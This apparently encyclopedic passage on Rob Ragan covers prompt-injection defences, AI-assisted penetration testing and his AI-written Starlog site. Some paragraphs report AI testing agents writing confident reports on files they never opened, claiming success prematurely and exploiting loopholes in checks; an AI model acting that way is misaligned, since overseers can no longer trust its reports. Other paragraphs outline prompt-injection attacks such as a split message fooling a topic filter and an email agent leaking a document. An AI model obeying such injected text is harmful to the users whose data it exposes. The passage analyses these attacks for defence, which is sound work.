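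Later research supports his doubts about filters, even filters much more sophisticated than a list. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study of 12 published defences that relied on the model or on filters around it. Most had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but attacks that researchers designed for each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

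An allow list works best for a narrow support bot. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use a furniture retailer's chatbot as an example. One design uses a filter to check whether each message is about furniture. An attacker can defeat it by putting a question about sofas and an unrelated request in the same message, because the filter gives one answer for the whole message. In a stricter design, the developers list requests that an honest customer might make. The system compares each message with the list and, if there is a close enough match, carries out the listed request.

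An attacker may still get around the comparison, though they can only get something on the list. But the bot will turn away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't foresee. A shop can reduce this problem by passing those customers to a person, which Ragan recommended for sensitive subjects such as refunds and discounts. Putting "cancel an order" on the list is safe only if the application checks that the order belongs to the customer.

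If the shop only writes the list into the model's instructions, a prompt injection can override it like any other instruction. Ordinary software that enforces the list from outside the model is much harder to manipulate this way. Ragan discussed this kind of separation on a panel with two security specialists from Moveworks, which makes AI assistants for businesses. Bishop Fox's *Practical Measures for AI and LLM Security* says a model should not make security decisions, and credits this advice to the panel as a whole. Moveworks therefore doesn't let its models determine who a user is or what that user may do.

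The advice is harder to apply to general assistants and to agents, which plan a task and carry it out with tools. People want an agent because it can do things nobody listed in advance, so limiting it to a short list of allowed actions removes much of its value, while a long list still leaves an attacker many actions to exploit. By August 2026 Bishop Fox's consultants were testing agents too, and three of Ragan's colleagues presented their findings in the company's *Where AI Breaks* (2026).

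An email assistant must be able to read, search and send messages. An attacker needs only those three permitted actions to find a confidential document and email it to themselves. The assistant can commit to a plan before it reads anything from outside. If the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it will then only read the calendar and write to the boss's address. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can still change the message's contents.

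Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about prompt injection, found a similar problem in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its default list of permitted websites had 71 domains from which programmers commonly download software, and Willison noted that any of them might offer a way to leak data. OpenAI suggested also limiting the agent to requests that fetch information. Willison thought this was wise, but the link in the Salesforce test sent data out in this kind of request.

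By 2025 and 2026, researchers were mostly trying to limit the damage a misled model could do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues concluded that developers could secure agents built for one application, but that securing general-purpose agents "remains out of reach". *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026), a paper from November, combines fixed rules outside the model with human approval. This is close to Ragan's allow list, applied to actions instead of topics. But tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. The rules also need harder tests, because as of June 2026 researchers had mostly tried them against fixed sets of attacks, the same kind of test that had made the earlier filters look strong.

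Recorded incidents are a poor guide to how urgent prompt injection is. Practitioners ranked it first in OWASP's 2026 list, but Infosecurity Magazine reported that it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says this is because companies work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks become public. That is plausible but difficult to check. The NCSC's advice applies whether or not OWASP is right. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, a language model may be unsuitable for a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains after careful design.

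## Using AI for penetration tests and for publishing, 2025–2026

While his clients were adding language models to their products, Ragan was also working on how testers could use AI. On 20 March 2025 he joined "The Promise and Perils of AI", a Dark Reading panel listed in Bishop Fox's *Rob Ragan Spoke at Cybersecurity's Most Promising New and Emerging Technologies* (2025). On 29 May, in the CyberScoop interview *Bishop Fox's Rob Ragan on the 'Iron Man' suit for pen testers*, he described his goal as an "Iron Man suit" for human testers. In the films, the suit makes its wearer much stronger, but he still decides what to do with it. The interview also covered lessons from developing AI tools, so he had probably been building some for a while.

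Four of Ragan's colleagues discussed AI in *Custom Payload Evasion, Chained Network-to-Physical Breach, and Satellite Hacking*, a Bishop Fox podcast episode from May 2026. They thought it helped only testers who already knew what they were doing, but that testers who didn't use it were falling behind.

### Cosmos AI

Cosmos AI, the software behind Bishop Fox's AI-assisted tests of web applications, is the closest thing the firm has announced to such a suit. Ragan presented the testing service on 9 February 2026 in the Bishop Fox blog post *Most Security Programs Test a Fraction of Their Applications. That Changes Today*. Clients can't buy the software or run it themselves. Bishop Fox's *Meet Cosmos AI* describes it as an internal engine for the firm's testers that is not fully autonomous and does not replace them.

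Ragan's starting point was that most companies' applications have never been tested by an expert. A traditional penetration test begins with calls about its scope, questionnaires, a contract and weeks of scheduling. A company with 200 applications can't repeat that process 200 times a year, so it tests only the most important ones.

With Cosmos AI, the client submits a web address, and login details if it wants the pages behind the login tested. AI agents then log in, map the application's functions and try possible attacks. A Bishop Fox consultant checks whether each suspected flaw is real and exploitable, decides how serious it is for that client, and verifies the steps that reproduce it. Flaws appear on the client's dashboard, as validated findings, only after the consultant has confirmed them. According to the press release, Bishop Fox (2026), the first findings usually arrive within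 hours or days and the final results within five business days.

Ragan presented the end of compulsory scoping calls as an advantage. It may well be one for a routine application, but clients also use those calls to tell testers what they must not touch, such as a live payment system. Clients can still review the scope, and Bishop Fox says that its agents work within set limits.

Ragan also wrote that organisations testing 30 per cent of their applications "can realistically target 80%" for the same annual spending. This is the firm's own estimate, and he gave no prices, client results or calculation to support it in that post or in another version, Bishop Fox's *What If Requesting a Penetration Test Was as Simple*.

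Under this estimate, a company with 200 applications would go from 60 tests a year to 160 on the same budget, so the average cost of a test would have to fall by more than 60 per cent. Ragan attributed the saving to removing overhead, but calls, contracts and scheduling seem unlikely to make up that much of the cost. Much of the saving would probably have to come from consultants spending less time on each application, and Bishop Fox has not published how many hours they spend.

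### The argument for human checking

Ragan argued for keeping the consultants because language models are inconsistent and make things up, which can damage programmers' trust in a security team. Suppose the online shop's security team reports a flaw in the checkout page, and two programmers spend a day looking for it before they realise that it doesn't exist. They will take the next report less seriously, even if it is correct. Once programmers stop trusting the security team, Ragan argued, testing can become a formality.

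Ragan predicted that by the third "sprint" (a work period, usually of a week or two), programmers would switch off a tool with a 20 per cent false-alarm rate. He cited no study for the figure, so it is best read as an illustration. His general point, that programmers abandon tools that raise too many false alarms, is sound, and it also applied to the scanners of his time at SPI Dynamics.

### The financial-services test

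The most detailed evidence on Cosmos AI is an undated case study, Bishop Fox's *How Cosmos AI and Human Expertise Work Together to Strengthen Application Security*. In it, a financial-services company trying out the service supplied a test application that had user accounts, transfers, trading and administrator functions.

Cosmos AI first identified the software the application was built with and where it was hosted. It then logged in as an administrator and found more than 20 API endpoints, the addresses where the application accepts requests. It used these to draw up tasks for eight AI agents, each with its own speciality, such as injection attacks or combining several flaws. The agents finished in 3 hours and 17 minutes. A consultant then reviewed their results and tested further by hand.

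The agents reported 35 suspected flaws. The consultant confirmed 12 and rejected 11 as false alarms. The remaining 12 were presumably duplicates, which the consultant also removed. The consultant then found eight flaws that the agents had missed, which brought the total to 20:

| Severity | Found by the AI | Found only by the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
| Low | 3 | 1 |
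| Informational | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 12 | 8 |

The agents' best result was finding that the transfer function accepted negative amounts. When one agent tried to send minus $1,000,000 to another account, the application credited the attacker with a million dollars. The agents also found that five transfers sent at the same moment could all spend the same money. Older scanners tend to miss such flaws, as they miss the problem with the shop's invoices.

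However, the AI had rated the negative transfer as low severity, and the consultant raised it to high. In all, the consultant raised or lowered the ratings of 9 of the 12 confirmed flaws. The agents also missed 4 of the 10 high-severity flaws. One was a SQL injection in the account search, which is surprising because scanners have looked for SQL injection for about twenty years. Another was a missing login check on a function that resets the database.

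If the remaining 12 reports were duplicates, nearly half of the 23 distinct reports were false alarms. That is more than twice the rate at which Ragan expected programmers to give up on a tool, so the test supports the view that raw AI reports need checking. It is weaker evidence for the service as a whole. Bishop Fox advertises "zero false positives" in the final report, but this means only that its own consultant believed every finding. The figures would not include flaws that both the agents and the consultant missed. The test can't support the 80 per cent estimate, because no second consultant tested the application without AI and the firm didn't publish the cost or the consultant's hours.

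### The case for automated validation

Makers of autonomous testing systems agree that the AI's reports must be checked, but they don't think a person has to do it. The best-known of these companies is XBOW. According to NYU Tandon's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*, its system submitted 285 vulnerabilities and reached the top of the US leaderboard on HackerOne, where companies reward outsiders for reporting flaws. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a New York University professor who worked on the system, distrusts language models' reports as much as Ragan does. He checks them with ordinary programs, which give the same answer every time.

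In the Black Hat talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, Dolan-Gavitt (2025) explained how such a check can work. The tester hides a long random code where only a successful attacker could read it. If the AI returns the code, the flaw is almost certainly real, because nobody could guess it. A reliable check is harder to write when the target's owner hasn't helped set one up, because models tend to exploit loopholes.

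A check can also be too strict. If the AI reports that an attacker can read any file on a server, the checking program could require a working script that fetches whatever file the program specifies. This would let through fewer false alarms than requiring a single web request that returns one well-known system file, but it would also reject more real flaws that the AI couldn't turn into a script.

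By 2026 companies were selling this kind of checking as a standard feature. XBOW describes separate validators that reproduce each attack, and it labels the newer kinds of flaw for which its checks are less settled. In SiliconANGLE's *Offensive security is entering a full-fledged 'chaos phase'* (2026), a segment sponsored by XBOW, the company's security chief, Nico Waisman, said clients can see everything the AI did and replay the attack step by step. Pentera Apps, a rival product, also logs the AI's actions and produces attack scripts that can be rerun, according to The Hacker News' *The Harness Is the Hard Part of Agentic Pentesting* (2026). The client's own programmers can run a working script, which makes it better evidence than a consultant's word.

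The strongest argument for automated checking is volume. XBOW's *Drowning in Findings* describes security staff as the constraint, since companies keep producing more software without hiring more people to secure it. XBOW says it has found more than 14,000 previously unknown flaws. At one hour each, checking that many by hand would take one person about seven years. XBOW's total doesn't show how many false alarms got through or how many flaws the system missed.

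Checking by a second language model is less convincing. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing system that wrote a confident report on files it had never opened, without any error message. *Automation-Exploit* (2026) presents a system in which a separate reviewer agent checks each claimed success against the logs, because the attacking agents tend to claim success too early. Cloudflare recommends using different models for discovery and validation. These measures should catch many mistakes, but two models can still miss the same ones. The target may also send back misleading evidence, a problem researchers built the *ATOBench* (2026) benchmark to study.

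Some flaws are hard for any program to confirm. One false alarm in the financial-services test was a report that an administrator could open another administrator's data. An automated check could have confirmed this, but the application allowed it on purpose. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) argues that agents can write checks for an application's own rules. That should work for obvious rules, such as that nobody should gain money by sending it. When only the owner knows the rule, the model has to guess it, and a wrong guess makes the check unreliable.

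Ragan's argument therefore shows that programmers shouldn't get unchecked reports, but not that a person must check every one. A program can confirm a stolen file or a command run on the server more cheaply than a consultant, and probably more consistently. People are still more useful for judging permissions and severity. Bureau Veritas, an inspection company, sells a compromise in which XBOW's agents explore the application and human experts lead the test. *Human-led, AI-assisted testing*, an opinion piece from July (Peapell, 2026), also argues that people should be in charge because they understand risk. Bishop Fox and XBOW both have a commercial interest in this debate, since Bishop Fox sells its consultants' expertise and XBOW's product reduces the need for it.

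### Starlog

Ragan's other AI project of 2026, Starlog, had much less human checking. It is a website of AI-written articles about open-source software, mainly security tools and AI agents. Its *Contributors* page credits the site to Rob Ragan, almost certainly the same man. The author page describes the site's founder as a security researcher who has spent two decades breaking into systems.

The GitHub account that promoted Starlog's articles, basicScandal, also has links to Ragan. Its stored profile named Bishop Fox and San Francisco, where Ragan once managed the firm's team, and linked to a page for booking paid calls with him. The profile and the booking page also linked to the same personal website. This supports the identification of Starlog's founder, but it doesn't show who was using the account when it promoted Starlog.

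A Starlog article begins when a contributor "stars", or bookmarks, a project on GitHub. Anthropic's Claude model reads the project's source code and writes the article. After the article is automatically scored for quality, Starlog publishes it under the contributor's name. Contributors can review articles before they appear. Starlog charged $29 a month for ten articles. Ragan's author page listed 1,135 articles in April 2026 and 1,661 in June.

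The blogger hrbrmstr, the site's main critic, wrote about it in *Starlog And The Case Of The Missing 'LLM' Tag* and three later posts. In early April 2026 basicScandal opened an issue, a public note normally used to report a bug, on one of hrbrmstr's GitHub projects to announce a "deep-dive article" on Starlog and offer a badge linking to it, along with a way to opt out. A search found 383 such issues in five days, 186 of them on 3 April. About two-thirds of the projects were developer tools or security software. The blogger suspected that the badges were meant to improve Starlog's search ranking.

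None of the articles was labeled as AI-written, and all those hrbrmstr collected had Ragan's byline. The blogger called the campaign spam but found the articles accurate and substantial, with an unusually honest section on each project's limitations. hrbrmstr wrote that it was "genuinely unclear" whether the campaign did any harm. In an update later that day, the blogger added that the contributors page did disclose what the site was, but still advised people to close the issue and leave out the badge.

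That disclosure is clear enough for someone thinking of subscribing, but a reader who arrives from a search engine sees only an article with a security expert's name on it. The title of Starlog's *BishopFox/llm-testing-findings* calls the findings templates that Ragan helps to maintain "The Missing Standard". A reader who took the article for Ragan's own writing would think he was praising his own project. A one-line disclosure at the top of each article would have prevented the confusion. Starlog evidently values such openness, since its newsletter of 25 May, Starlog (2026), scored 51 software projects on their transparency about using AI, with an average score of 23 out of 100.

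By 12 April the issues and the basicScandal account had disappeared from GitHub, according to *Starlog And The Case Of The Missing Issues And Owner* (hrbrmstr, 2026). The blogger couldn't tell whether someone at Bishop Fox had made the decision or the account's owner had acted alone.

A later post qualified the praise for the articles' accuracy. hrbrmstr (2026), in *The [GitHub] Stars Are Better Off Without Us*, examined an article on Project Sonar, a collection of internet scans by the security company Rapid7. The article described the project well but left out that Rapid7 had ended free access for researchers in February 2022. This is a serious omission for anyone hoping to use the data, and a specialist editor could have caught it. The post examined one article out of more than a thousand, so it doesn't show how common such omissions are.

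In *Starlog And The Case Of The Missing Feed*, hrbrmstr (2026) reported that in May the site's news feed was empty and every article was dated that month. The blogger took this as a deliberate attempt to hide the publishing record, but acknowledged that the pattern looked like a bulk re-import. Moving the articles to a new system could also have reset the dates. The criticism of the feed's description is easier to confirm, because the description still promised "expert-curated" articles by Ragan and nothing on the contributors page suggests that an expert checked each one. By June the author page had dropped a sentence saying that he "curates expert deep-dives".

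Ragan doesn't appear to have replied to the criticism in public, and none of the four posts mentions a response from him.
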